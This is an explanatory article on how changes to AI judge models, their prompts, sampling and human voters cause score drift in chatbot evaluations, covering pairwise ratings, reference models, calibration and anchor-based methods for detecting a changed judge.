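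Editing a judge's prompt can change scores more than switching to a new model. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) tested both changes on about 1,500 AI assistant replies from the HelpSteer2 dataset. One test replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge. The other kept Gemini 3.1 Pro but used a new prompt that told it to keep the top score for flawless work and to choose the lower score when torn between two. The table shows the average changes, converted to points on the dataset's five-step scale.

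| Quality | New model, same prompt | Same model, stricter prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | +0.26 | −0.61 |
| Correctness | −0.03 | −0.48 |
| Coherence | +0.09 | −0.37 |
| Complexity | +0.20 | −0.17 |
| Verbosity | +0.29 | +0.10 |

The stricter prompt lowered helpfulness scores by twice as much as the company's judge drifted between March and June. The replies stayed in mostly the same order, and the old and new helpfulness scores had a correlation of 0.90, but only 45% of replies kept exactly the same score. The model change may be larger than an ordinary update because it also replaced a Pro model with a Flash one.

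Rewording a judge's instructions can change how harshly it marks compared with other judges, even if the new wording doesn't ask for stricter marking. When Sunkavalli paraphrased the marking instructions for essays, the order of the judges from most lenient to harshest stayed similar in Portuguese (rank correlation 0.89) but changed more in English (0.56).

Sampling affects single scores a lot but averages only a little. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a judge scored the same replies five times, and the typical standard deviation was 0.07 at temperature 0, 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1. Even temperature 0 doesn't remove all the randomness. In Yagubyan's comparisons, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. The remaining randomness probably comes from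 small rounding differences when servers process many requests together.

If repeated scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, though, averaging over 500 conversations reduces the sampling error to about 0.04. In Sunkavalli's study, changing the temperature from 0 to 0.7 moved each judge's average by no more than 9 points out of 1,000. Sampling is therefore unlikely to explain a shift of 0.3 on a five-point scale.

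Finally, the average may fall because users bring harder problems in June. The judge hasn't drifted, and would still give the March conversations their old scores. But a judge isn't equally severe on all material. Relative to human marks, the judges in Sunkavalli's study shifted by between −0.84 and +0.42 standard deviations from one set of essays to another. The two sets differed in language, scale and type of student, so we can't tell which difference caused the shifts. So an unchanged judge could become harsher on average because the mix of conversations has changed.

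### Offset, weights and response curve

When the model itself has changed, there is more that can go wrong than a change in severity. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, describe a judge's score for an item *x* as

*s*(*x*) = *g*(*w* · *z*(*x*) + *b*).

Here *z*(*x*) is the judge's assessment of the item on each criterion, such as sympathy or practical help. The weights *w* determine how much each criterion counts, and the offset *b* raises or lowers every total by the same amount. The response curve *g* converts the total into a score. A new version of the judge can change the offset, the weights or the curve without changing the other two.

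Suppose a judge rates chatbot A's reply to the upset job applicant 5 for sympathy and 2 for practical help, and chatbot B's reply 2 for sympathy and 5 for practical help. The old judge's score is 0.7 times the sympathy rating plus 0.3 times the practical help rating, with no offset.

| Change in the judge | A | B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.1 | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| Offset falls by 0.3 | 3.8 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
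| The two weights swap | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.5 |
| Response curve becomes nearly flat | 4.06 | 3.94 | 4.0 |

Changing the offset keeps the replies in the same order, and here adding 0.3 would restore the old scores. Swapping the weights reverses the order but leaves the average at 3.5, so the average alone would not reveal the change. No rule for converting old scores into new ones can correct for the swap, because two replies that used to tie may now get different scores. With the nearly flat curve, both replies round to 4, so the judge can no longer separate them, although the higher average looks like leniency.

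We can't observe the judge's assessments on each criterion, so Zhang and Yang infer the kind of change from the pattern of scores instead of measuring the weights.

### Three version changes

Zhang and Yang tested three pairs of downloadable models, whose weights they could keep fixed. The models scored machine-learning research proposals based on conference submissions. One set had 48 proposals, some chosen because they were clearly sound or clearly flawed. The larger pool had 220 proposals for Qwen and Gemma and 300 for Mistral. The shifts below are in standard deviations.

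| Version change | Shift on the 48 proposals | Shift on the larger pool | Share of the top 30% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.31 more lenient | 0.33 more lenient | 37% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.30 stricter | 0.11 stricter | 39% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.65 more lenient | 0.45 more lenient | 59% |

Part of the turnover in the last column is noise, because a judge that scores the same proposals twice also changes its top 30%. Beyond this noise, the version change added about 12 percentage points for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral.

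Qwen's drift is the closest to a constant offset. Its average score clearly shifted (95% interval 0.24 to 0.43 on the larger pool), and the new version was better at separating sound proposals from flawed ones. Correcting for the average shift would still leave most of the differences on individual proposals. A straight-line conversion fitted to the whole pool removed less than 8% of the variation in those differences. Much of this variation was probably noise, since Qwen's shift on each proposal was only weakly repeatable.

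The direction of Gemma's drift is uncertain because the interval for the larger pool includes zero. The average shift is also small because large shifts in opposite directions offset each other. Gemma 4 was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on the proposals that human reviewers had rated lowest, and 0.43 more lenient on those they had rated highest. This may well be an improvement, since Gemma 4's scores followed the reviewers' ratings of soundness more closely than the other five judges' scores did. But if a judge of chatbots changed in this way, strong chatbots would seem to improve and weak ones to get worse, even if none of the chatbots had changed.

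The new version of Mistral, 3.2, gave 93% of the proposals in the pool the same score. It still wrote specific reasons for each score and listed slightly more defects for flawed proposals than for sound ones, so the problem was in turning the assessment into a number. Changing the temperature made no difference, but paraphrasing the prompt restored part of the spread in scores. The model worked much better on code review, where the most common score covered only 31% of the items. An evaluator who saw only the higher average on proposals would have thought the model had become more lenient.

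Among hosted models, GPT-5.5 was 0.73 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4 on the larger pool, while DeepSeek's v4-pro was 0.42 standard deviations more lenient than v4-flash on the 48 proposals. An evaluator therefore can't assume that newer judges are harsher. Zhang and Yang propose a check of about 200 calls to identify the kind of change before using a new judge.

### Why supplying the same facts didn't help

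These shifts may occur because the newer model has more knowledge. Its training data may even include the paper that a proposal came from. Qwen 3.6 could identify 29% of the proposals, and Qwen 3.5 could identify 12%. If knowledge explains the shifts, giving both versions the same facts should eliminate them.

Zhang and Yang therefore attached five or six facts to each proposal. The gap shrank only from 0.32 to 0.24 standard deviations for Qwen, and from 0.26 to 0.23 for Gemma. They then attached general facts about the field, with no useful information about the particular proposal, and the gap fell to 0.15 for both models. Any effect of the added facts seems to have come from the prompt's format, since irrelevant facts narrowed the gap at least as much as relevant ones.

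This is less surprising given that the relevant facts described things like the method and the datasets, and matched only about 5% of the flaws that human reviewers had found. The test therefore rules out a lack of basic information as the explanation, but the newer version may still know more about what counts as a flaw. Lists of defects matched 29% of the reviewers' flaws, and narrowed the gap for Qwen but not for Mistral. Zhang and Yang didn't test facts written by experts.

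Two judges can also have the same information and notice different things in it. Zhang and Yang had another model compare the reasons the old and new versions gave. When a score had moved by at least a point, the reasons usually differed in substance for Gemma and Mistral, and in about half of cases for Qwen. These differences are a problem for the simple model of drift, which assumes that both versions make the same assessments and differ only in how they turn them into scores.

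### Essays and conference papers

Sunkavalli, who fixed the hypotheses before collecting the data, studied more version changes. Twelve judges each scored 977 Portuguese practice essays three times. The essays were for ENEM, a Brazilian exam marked from 0 to 1,000.

| Version change | Average shift, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | 45 more lenient |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | 133 stricter |
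| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | 19 stricter |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | 125 more lenient |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 Maverick | 71 stricter |

All five shifts were too large to be chance, and Claude Sonnet's scores moved in opposite directions in successive updates. If a school had switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two equally good classes, the second class would have seemed 133 points worse, about three quarters of the standard deviation of the human marks. The school could not have detected this from the correlation with human marks, which rose slightly, from 0.51 to 0.53.

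This large shift didn't carry over to English essays. On the four English sets, Sonnet 4.5 marked below the trained graders by an average of 21.7% of the score range, and Sonnet 4.6 by 18.4%. Sonnet 4.6 was therefore slightly more lenient than Sonnet 4.5 in English, though it had been much harsher in Portuguese. The small reversal may depend on the wording of the English instructions, but an evaluator clearly couldn't have used the Portuguese result to correct the English scores.

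Guo studied AI models' reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2027, a machine-learning conference that rates papers from 1 to 4. The share of papers rated 3 or 4 was 52 percentage points lower with Claude Opus 5.5 than with Claude Opus 4.6 (183 papers), and 53 points lower with Gemini 4 Hydrogen than with Gemini 3.8 Flash (60 papers). The average rating fell by only about half a point, because nearly all the ratings were 2s and 3s. A company that releases a chatbot only if it scores at least 4 out of 5 could likewise see a large change in how many chatbots pass after a modest drift in the judge's scores.

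Guo also tested some other possible causes. Rerunning the same version on the main sample of 24 papers moved at most five across the line between favourable and unfavourable. Changes to the prompt or the software moved a single version's share of favourable ratings by up to 25 points, but the gap between the old and new versions was always at least 43 points. Telling the judges to give only the top 30% of papers a 3 or 4 didn't help, because Opus 4.6 still gave 92% of papers a favourable rating and Opus 5.5 gave 12%.

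To see where the strictness came from, Guo removed the ratings from both Opus versions' critiques and had each version rate both sets. Replacing the older critiques with the newer ones lowered the share of favourable ratings by an average of 35 points. After another model rewrote the critiques in neutral language, the newer ones typically listed 27 weaknesses and the older ones 12. A model that checked these weaknesses against the papers found support for 83% of the newer ones and 87% of the older ones. The newer version seems to have become harsher partly by finding more real faults. A new judge of chatbots might likewise notice that B never asked the job applicant a question. B's lower score would then be fair but still not comparable with the March score.

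### Conversations

Zhang and Yang, Sunkavalli and Guo all studied how judges score written work, not conversations. Li's experiment is closer to scoring conversations because it used replies by AI assistants. Scores in that experiment shifted by up to 0.29 points on a five-step scale after a model change.

Ayyagari had different judges score the same answers from ten chatbots to the questions in MT-Bench. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the answers an average of 8.33 out of 10, and Sonnet 4.6 gave them 7.64. On a scale from 1 to 5, that drop would be about 0.3 points, the same as in the March-to-June example. The judges scored each turn separately and didn't see the first turn when scoring the second, so this isn't quite a test of whole conversations. Switching to another company's judge made a bigger difference, with Gemini 2.5 Pro giving an average of 9.58.

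The evidence for longer conversations covers replacing one judge with another, but not updating the same judge. In *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn dialogue, Qwen 3.6 gave 22 models an average of 63.8%, compared with 59.0% from GPT-5.2 and 60.1% from DeepSeek-V4 Pro. The judges' rankings of the models correlated at 0.98 or higher. Switching from GPT-5.2 to Qwen 3.6 halfway through a year would therefore raise the average score by almost five points but hardly change the ranking, though two models with close scores could still swap places.

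More specific questions may make scores less sensitive to the judge. *Do Multi-Turn Conversational Capabilities Carry Over from Text to Speech?* (2026) had a judge from a different model family repeat 37,826 judgments on individual rubric items. The two judges agreed on 93.4% to 95.3% of them, depending on the chatbot and the test condition. This level of agreement doesn't rule out drift. If two judges disagree on 6% of pass-or-fail items, the pass rate stays the same when the disagreements go equally in both directions, but falls by six percentage points when the new judge is always the stricter one.

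## What a changed judge does to pairwise ratings

If the company in the last section had asked the June judge to compare the two chatbots, the judge's extra strictness would have applied to both and favored neither. But other changes in a judge can still shift pairwise ratings, and some can reverse their order.

### Which changes cancel

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a judge's log-odds of preferring conversation *x* to conversation *y* are the difference between two scores:

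log(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*y*).

Suppose each score is a weighted sum of the judge's assessments on each criterion, *w* · *z*, plus an offset *b* for overall harshness, as in Zhang and Yang's model of drift. Then

*s*(*x*) − *s*(*y*) = (*w* · *z*(*x*) + *b*) − (*w* · *z*(*y*) + *b*) = *w* · (*z*(*x*) − *z*(*y*)).

If a judge becomes harsher by the same amount towards both conversations, the offset cancels and the comparison doesn't change. Andrich explains in *Relationships Between the Thurstone and Rasch Approaches to Item Scaling* that paired comparison removes each person's own parameter through the design of the experiment, whereas with direct responses the analyst has to remove it statistically.

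Pairwise ratings still depend on the judge's weights. In the last section's example, a judge that gave sympathy a weight of 0.7 and practical help 0.3 scored A's reply to the job applicant 4.1 and B's 2.9. If these scores are on the log-odds scale, A leads by 1.2, or about 208 Elo points.

| Change in the judge | Difference in score | A's win rate | A's lead in Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | 77% | 208 |
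| Becomes 0.3 harsher | 1.2 | 77% | 208 |
| Weights become equal | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| Weights swap | −1.2 | 23% | −208 |
| Sensitivity halves | 0.6 | 65% | 104 |

Sensitivity is how strongly the judge's choices respond to a difference in quality. If it halves, every gap between ratings halves, so a 100-point lead (a 64% win rate) becomes a 50-point lead (57%) even though the chatbots haven't changed. The ranking stays the same, but the evaluator needs about four times as many comparisons to detect the smaller lead.

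Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, write this as (*s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ)/σₖ, where a larger σₖ means judge *k* is less sensitive. They point out that σ can't be determined when there is only one judge. If all the gaps shrink by half, the judge may have become less sensitive or the chatbots more alike, and the verdicts fit both explanations equally well.

For the judge's offset to cancel, the same judge must also assess both conversations at the same time. Some evaluators turn stored scores into comparisons by counting the higher-scoring chatbot as the winner on each prompt. If the March judge scored A and the June judge scored B, the two offsets differ and don't cancel. A June judge that is 0.3 points harsher lowers every B score by 0.3, so these comparisons contain all the drift in the original scores.

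### Harsher voters on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena voters compare two models' answers, but they can also vote "both are bad", which is an absolute judgment. Arena's records therefore show what happens to both kinds of judgment as voters change. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzes 1.26 million blind votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions were fixed.

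For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.7 percentage points a month, from an average of 17%. Returning voters became harsher, and newcomers were harsher on their first recorded vote than earlier newcomers. Chen and colleagues identified voters by network address, so some recorded voters may be several people. Controlling for the language, topic and difficulty of the prompts hardly reduced the trend.

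The choice of winner was much steadier. In 2024, when voters cast 92% of these votes, the stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend. The 95% interval allows a change of about 2 points either way over seven months, while the share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points.

This is good evidence that harshness cancels in practice, but a weaker test of changes in taste. The stronger model's share fell in 2023, at one point by more than 9 points, though the early votes were few and covered a small set of models. As Chen and colleagues acknowledge, the overall share can also hide opposite changes in different pairs. If voters had come to prefer warm models to terse ones, some stronger models would have gained and others lost.

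Harsher judging can also affect the ratings through the way an evaluator counts votes. Suppose the stronger model wins two thirds of the decisive votes, and every other vote counts as half a win for each model. If decisive votes fall from 70% to 56% of the total because voters reject more answers, the stronger model's lead shrinks from 83 Elo points to 66. Leaving "both are bad" votes out of the fit would prevent most of this shrinkage.

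### A new judge with different taste

Replacing the judge can change the weights all at once. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five model judges reassess 4,000 Arena battles between nine chatbots. They used Kendall's tau to compare each judge's ranking with the human voters' ranking. Tau is 1 when two orders are the same and about 0 when they are unrelated. Tau was 0.89 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 0.67 for Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, and 0.17 for GPT-6 Luna.

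Luna favoured Anthropic's chatbots by 24.5 percentage points more than the voters did, enough to turn an even match into a 186-point Elo lead. Luna is an OpenAI model, so it wasn't favouring its own maker. It ran with reasoning switched off, which may have contributed.

More comparisons didn't fix the disagreements. On 23 pairs where the voters had a clear favourite, Haiku and Flash-Lite each reliably agreed with the voters on 22 after only 25 comparisons. Opus failed to reliably agree with them on 8 pairs and Luna on 16, even with up to 100 comparisons per pair. The voters weren't necessarily right, but a company that switched from Flash-Lite to Luna would get a very different ranking of the same chatbots.

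An error margin calculated with one judge doesn't cover how much the result could change with another. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* gives an example from Arena-Hard, a benchmark that compares models with a fixed baseline. With one judge, Gemini-2.5 ranked second, with a win rate of 79.0%, plus or minus 2 points. With another, it ranked eighth, at 49.1%, plus or minus 2.5. The difference is about 236 Elo points, while the stated margins were only about 20.

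Moving to the next version of the same judge may matter less. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax M2 on three sets of pairwise judgments and one set of grades for single answers. On the pairwise sets, 18 tests compared each judge's accuracy with that of the next size or release. After correction for the number of tests, only two differences remained significant, both between the two smallest Qwen3 models. Successive MiniMax releases never differed by more than 2.2 percentage points.

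The ratings could still have changed. Two judges that are each right 80% of the time can disagree on up to 40% of pairs, and if the new judge's mistakes favour one chatbot, that chatbot's rating rises. In discussing what they call evaluator-replacement ambiguity, Yang and colleagues similarly point out that accuracy alone can't explain why a result changed with the judge.

Even a clear improvement in the judge can move the ratings. When Yang and colleagues padded answers with harmless filler, they measured a length bias of 55% for the smallest Qwen3 model and about 13% for the MiniMax models. An evaluator who switched from that Qwen3 model to a MiniMax model would probably see long-winded chatbots lose points. The new ratings would be fairer, but the drop wouldn't mean those chatbots had got worse.

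### Mixing old and new verdicts

After changing judges, evaluators often keep the old verdicts and fit one set of ratings to the old and new verdicts together. Differences in harshness still cancel because each verdict comes from a single judge, but differences in taste affect the ratings. If the old judge prefers A 60% of the time and the new one prefers B 60% of the time, equal numbers of verdicts from each produce a tie, which doesn't match either judge's preferences. Qian and colleagues show that when several judges give probabilities for the same pairs, an ordinary pooled fit gives the same ratings as averaging their probabilities first.

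A change in sensitivity doesn't change a single judge's ranking, but it can reverse a ranking that pools results from different judges. Suppose C is the best of three chatbots, and the new judge is half as sensitive as the old one.

| Verdicts | A's lead over B | C's lead over B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old judge on both pairs | 100 | 150 | C |
| New judge on both pairs | 50 | 75 | C |
| Old judge on A and B, new judge on C and B | 100 | 75 | A |

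Both judges would rank C first, but the pooled fit ranks A first because A's lead comes from comparisons made by the more sensitive judge. This can easily happen when a new chatbot is added after the judge has changed and no one repeats the old comparisons.

The remedy is to have the new judge compare A and B as well. It finds a lead of 50 points where the old judge found 100, which suggests that C's 75 points correspond to 150 on the old scale. Qian and colleagues automate this correction by estimating a σ for each judge together with the ratings, without human labels. They found that their method worked better than simple averaging on sets of machine-written text. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) also gives each judge its own reliability parameter.

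These methods need judges with overlapping comparisons, and they assume that the judges agree on the order of the chatbots and differ only in sensitivity. If the new judge prefers practical advice where the old one preferred sympathy, a single σ can't describe the difference, and the fit may treat the new judge as merely unreliable. It's safer to fit each judge's verdicts separately first, and combine them only if the chatbots both have judged rank in much the same order.

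The same problem arises when the prompts change. Singh and colleagues simulated a leaderboard with models that were good at different tasks. They changed the mix of tasks between two phases and retired some models along the way. The retirements alone completely changed the Bradley-Terry ranking, because the retired models had results only from the earlier mix. How often this happens on a real leaderboard depends on how much the prompts shift.

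Arena includes battles against retired models when it fits its ratings because they still contain information about the other models' strengths. The extra data makes the ratings more precise, but it makes them more accurate only if the old prompts and voters are similar enough to the new ones.

### Why a rating of 1300 can change its meaning

A chatbot's rating can change even when the chatbot and the judge stay the same. Suppose an evaluator always sets the average rating to 1000, and three chatbots have ratings of 900, 1000 and 1100. A fourth joins at 1300, which raises the average to 1075. The evaluator then has to lower every rating by 75 points, so the former leader drops from 1100 to 1025.

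Meta advertised a rating of 1417 for the experimental Llama 4 Maverick. In an example that LMArena published with its ranking software, using votes released in July 2025, the model has a rating of 1067. The ratings differ by 350 points because the example uses a different set of votes and the software's own zero point, not because Maverick got worse.

*CHARM* (2025), which presents a method for correcting models that predict people's preferences, reports that one model's rating on the Arena leaderboard rose by 43 points between two dates and another's by 62. Most of the rise was shared, since the gap between the two models changed by only 19 points.

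Raw win rates are even harder to compare over time, because the opponents improve. Chen and colleagues estimate that the average rating of the models in Arena's battles rose by 245 points between May 2023 and August 2024. A typical model from the start of that period would score only about 22% against one from the end. A rating corrects for stronger opponents, but not for changes in what people ask or like.

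Arena's prompts and votes change over time. In May 2026, it began counting battles that appear during ordinary chats with one model. These battles have longer, harder prompts and involve more coding. Arena discards the battles that users skip, so every counted vote picks a winner. Adding votes without ties may widen the gaps between ratings. In July, Arena recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from that month onwards.

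A chatbot rated 1300 this year may not be as good as one rated 1300 last year. It's better to have the same judges compare both chatbots on the same prompts. If the older chatbot is no longer available but its replies were saved, the judges can compare those with the new chatbot's replies to the same prompts.

### Fixing a reference model

A common way to keep ratings comparable is to give one model the same rating every time, say 1000, and measure the others from there. This prevents the shift when a strong new model joins. The method requires a fixed model that never changes, such as one with downloadable weights, and new comparisons against it in every period. If the fixed model has only old results, its rating doesn't reflect the preferences of current judges.

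One reference model sets the zero of the rating scale, but the size of a point can still change. If the judge's sensitivity halves, a chatbot 300 points above the reference drops to 150 above it. A second reference can reveal the change. If the two references used to be 200 points apart and are now 100 apart, the evaluator can double the new gaps. This assumes that all the gaps shrank equally, which a third reference can help check.

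Changes in taste are harder to correct. If judges get tired of the reference chatbot's cheerful style, every chatbot with a different style will seem to have improved. Using several references with different styles would reveal this, because the gaps between their ratings would change by different amounts. No single correction would be right for all the other chatbots.

References work best when the drift affects every model alike. Chen and colleagues tested whether it does, using the "both are bad" votes for 18 unchanged models. The share of these votes rose by an average of 1.40 percentage points a month. When they estimated the drift from pairs that didn't involve a given model and subtracted it from that model's results, the average trend fell to 0.19 points. Three models still had a significant upward trend and one had a downward one, so the drift wasn't quite the same for all of them.

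### Converting scores into win probabilities

Knowing a judge's sensitivity lets us correct the size of its rating gaps. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* makes this correction using human votes from Arena. Eight model judges each assessed about 25,000 battles between 55 models. They scored both answers from 1 to 10 on six criteria, with the answers shown in both orders, and the researchers averaged the differences into a single score gap, *s*.

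The researchers first used the score gaps only to decide which model had won. The resulting rankings were close to the human one, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.98, but the ratings were off by an average of 45.9 Elo points. Strong models were rated too high and weak ones too low. The researchers attribute this to the all-or-nothing verdicts, which counted a 9 to 8 win as much as an 8 to 2 win.

They then replaced each verdict with a win probability,

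*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−β*s*)),

and fitted the Bradley-Terry model to these probabilities instead. The number β says how much a one-point gap means for a particular judge, and the researchers chose it to match human votes that picked a winner. For each model they tested, they used only votes on the other models. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the judge, β was 0.36, so a one-point lead meant a 59% chance of winning. With Qwen3.5-27B it was 0.60, and the same lead meant 65%.

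The average error fell to 17.9 points, while the order of the models hardly changed. The method therefore corrects for a judge's sensitivity but not its preferences, and the researchers say it doesn't remove a judge's bias toward its own model family. An error of 18 points is small enough to place a new model roughly, but too large for choosing between models with similar ratings.

The size of the score gap seems to matter less than the researchers' explanation suggests. When they ignored it and counted every win as 0.75 of a win, the average error was 17.5 points, compared with 17.8 for their own method in the same test. They chose 0.75 with hindsight, which makes the result look better than it would in practice, but most of the improvement must come from shrinking exaggerated rating gaps. Fitting β is still more practical, because an evaluator can do it before knowing the right ratings.

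Combining judges can make the exaggeration worse. Taking the most common verdict of all eight judges improved the ranking slightly but raised the average error to 56 points, from 48 for single judges on the same battles. This is probably because a majority is more consistent than its members, so it turns slight preferences into reliable wins. Averaging the judges' win probabilities instead reduced the error to 16 points.

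An old value of β can still work on new data. For five judges, reusing it on newer Arena votes raised the average error only from 23.0 to 23.9 points. But prediction intervals meant to contain the human rating 90% of the time did so only 71% of the time, until the researchers recalculated them with newer human ratings. On French conversations, the score gaps of two Qwen judges hardly predicted people's choices, and the conversion made their rankings worse. Changing β can't fix this, because the judges' scores contain too little information.

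### Calibrated win rates

*From Scores to Signs* (Sood, 2026) applies a similar idea to comparing two chatbots. A cheap judge scores both chatbots' replies to every prompt, and a trusted judge, such as a group of people, labels a small share of the replies. The evaluator uses the labelled replies to fit a curve that converts score gaps to win probabilities, then averages the probabilities over all the prompts. If a new cheap judge's score gaps are half as large as the old one's, refitting the curve doubles its slope, β, and the estimated win rate stays the same.

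The evidence for how well this works is still thin. Sood reanalysed a public sample where GPT-4.1-nano was the cheap judge and GPT-5 supplied the trusted labels, so the results don't show agreement with people. When the cheap judge gave two replies to the same prompt different scores, it agreed with GPT-5 on which was better in 22 of 26 cases. But 18 of the 26 involved a deliberately unhelpful chatbot, and the judge agreed with GPT-5 on all of those. It agreed on four of the other eight, no better than guessing.

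Sood also warns that error margins will be too narrow if they are calculated as though the fitted curve were exact, since it comes from a small sample. The curve can be right on average but wrong for particular conversations. A judge that has come to overvalue practical advice might still predict the winner well when users want advice, but not when they want sympathy. Sood suggests letting the curve depend on features such as the topic or the length of the reply. That requires enough labels for each kind of conversation, including labels from people who wanted sympathy.

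## Detecting drift and repairing the record

The company whose judge became 0.3 points harsher between March and June can detect the change only if it kept the March conversations for the June judge to rescore.

### What to save before the first score

An evaluator needs the full transcripts, the exact prompts, the version and settings of every model, and the raw verdicts. A raw verdict is an individual score or choice, with its date, the order in which the judge saw the replies, and any reasons the judge gave. Averages aren't enough, because an average of 4.0 can come from a judge that uses the whole scale or from one that gives everything a 4.

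Sunkavalli's study of essay marking is a good example. It stored all 110,571 requests and responses word for word. When a judge gave a score that wasn't on the scale, Sunkavalli used the nearest allowed value in the analysis but kept the original score. The model calls cost about $460, so a small team could afford to build and rescore a record of this size.

### Choosing the anchor set

An anchor set is a fixed collection of human-labeled conversations that the judge scores repeatedly. (*Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* instead uses "anchor" to mean the fixed opponent in a pairwise benchmark.) The conversations have to stay available for years, so they should come from people who have agreed to let them be kept that long. Several people who resemble the chatbot's users should label each conversation.

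The anchors should range from very bad to very good. If they are all excellent, a judge that can no longer recognise a bad conversation will pass every check. Zhang and Yang used 48 anchors: 12 sound research proposals, 12 flawed ones and 24 ordinary ones. When they drew eight anchors at random from all 48, 62% of the draws couldn't show whether a judge separates sound proposals from flawed ones.

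A narrow range also makes it hard to convert old scores into new ones. The older Gemma judge scored all the anchors between 6 and 8, and a straight line fitted to those few values implied that one point from the old judge equaled 2.5 points from the new one. Applying that line to other proposals increased the average gap from 0.06 to 0.74 standard deviations.

The mix of good and bad anchors matters as well as their range. Suppose a new judge is 0.5 points harsher on good conversations and unchanged on bad ones. If half the anchors are good, it will seem 0.25 points harsher on average, but if 90% of real conversations are good, the true shift is 0.45. In Zhang and Yang's data, GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4 on the anchors but 0.73 stricter on the larger pool, while for Gemma the anchors overstated the shift. An evaluator can weight each type of anchor by how common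 it is in real use, or add a random sample of ordinary conversations and estimate the shift from those.

It's also a mistake to pick anchors by the old judge's scores and then use those scores as the baseline. The testing organisation ETS has studied this problem with human graders. *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025) gives an extreme example in which the second score is a coin toss between 1 and 2, whatever the first score was.

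| Responses chosen for rescoring | First average | Second average | Apparent drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 that scored 1 and 50 that scored 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | None |
| 10 that scored 1 and 90 that scored 2 | 1.9 | 1.5 | Stricter |
| 80 that scored 1 and 20 that scored 2 | 1.2 | 1.5 | More lenient |

The second scoring works the same way in all three rows, and only the selection differs. Real judges are less erratic, but a very high score is usually partly luck, so the conversation's next score tends to be lower. Donoghue and Sgammato recommend comparing the later scores with a second set of scores from the original occasion, separately for each first score. This is easy to do with a model judge. The anchors can be chosen by their human labels, and the judge can score them at least twice before monitoring starts.

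The number of anchors depends on the smallest shift that matters. In Sunkavalli's data, rescoring the same 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time. The smallest change, 19 points out of 1,000, needed about 100 essays. For a single test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting the shift, the number of anchors is roughly

(2.8 × *SD* / shift)²,

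where *SD* is the standard deviation of the changes in individual anchors' scores. If it is 0.6 points, detecting a shift of 0.3 takes about 31 anchors, and detecting a shift of 0.1 takes about 280.

### Telling a changed judge from a worse chatbot

When the average score falls, Li's method uses the anchors to tell whether the chatbot or the judge caused the drop. The anchors are finished conversations, so changes to the chatbot can't affect them, and apart from random variation, their scores move only if the judge has changed. The method has five steps.

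1. Before monitoring begins, the judge scores every anchor. The evaluator records the usual gap, which is the judge's score minus the human label, averaged over all the anchors.
2. During monitoring, the current judge scores a randomly drawn anchor at a steady rate, for example after every fifth conversation.
3. An imaginary bettor starts with $1 and bets that the judge has become harsher. Another bets that it has become more lenient. Each new anchor score raises or lowers their money.
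4. If either bettor's money reaches a set limit, the evaluator concludes that the judge has changed.
5. A separate test watches the ordinary conversations for a fall in quality. If it raises an alarm first, the evaluator waits for a fixed number of conversations before blaming the chatbot. If the anchor alarm comes before the end of this window, the verdict is "judge". Otherwise it is "system".

With scores on a scale from 0 to 1, each anchor score multiplies the first bettor's money by

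1 + *b* × (usual gap − new gap),

where *b* is the size of the bet, which may depend only on earlier results. Suppose *b* is 0.5 and the judge usually matches the human labels on average. If it now scores an anchor 0.1 below its label, the money grows by 5%. If it scores the next one 0.1 above, the money shrinks by 5%. With an unchanged judge, these gains and losses balance on average, so the bet is fair. If the judge has become harsher and the money grows by 5% each time, it passes $100 after 95 anchor scores.

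An evaluator can check the bettor's money as often as they like, because in a fair game the chance of ever turning $1 into $100 is at most 1 in 100. If it were higher, a bettor who stopped at $100 would come out ahead on average, which is impossible in a fair game. Li ran ten bets, one in each direction for each of five qualities, with a threshold of $100 each, so the total chance of ever wrongly concluding that the judge had drifted was at most 10%.

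The guarantee depends on knowing the usual gap exactly. Li could treat it as exact because the unchanged judge's anchor scores were read from storage. A live judge's scores vary from call to call, and a small error in the usual gap gives one of the bettors a slight advantage that grows over time. This is another reason to score the anchors several times at the start.

### How well it worked

Li simulated streams of 1,200 assistant replies, with a change after the first 300, and ran each condition 60 times. The judge scored one of 200 anchors after every five replies. When Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, the method detected a changed judge in all 60 runs. Detection typically took about 500 replies after the change, or 100 anchor scores. But the new judge was more lenient, so the switch could not have set off the alarm for falling quality. Li acknowledges that this result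 shows anchors can reveal a small change, but doesn't show that the method can tell whether the judge or the assistant changed.

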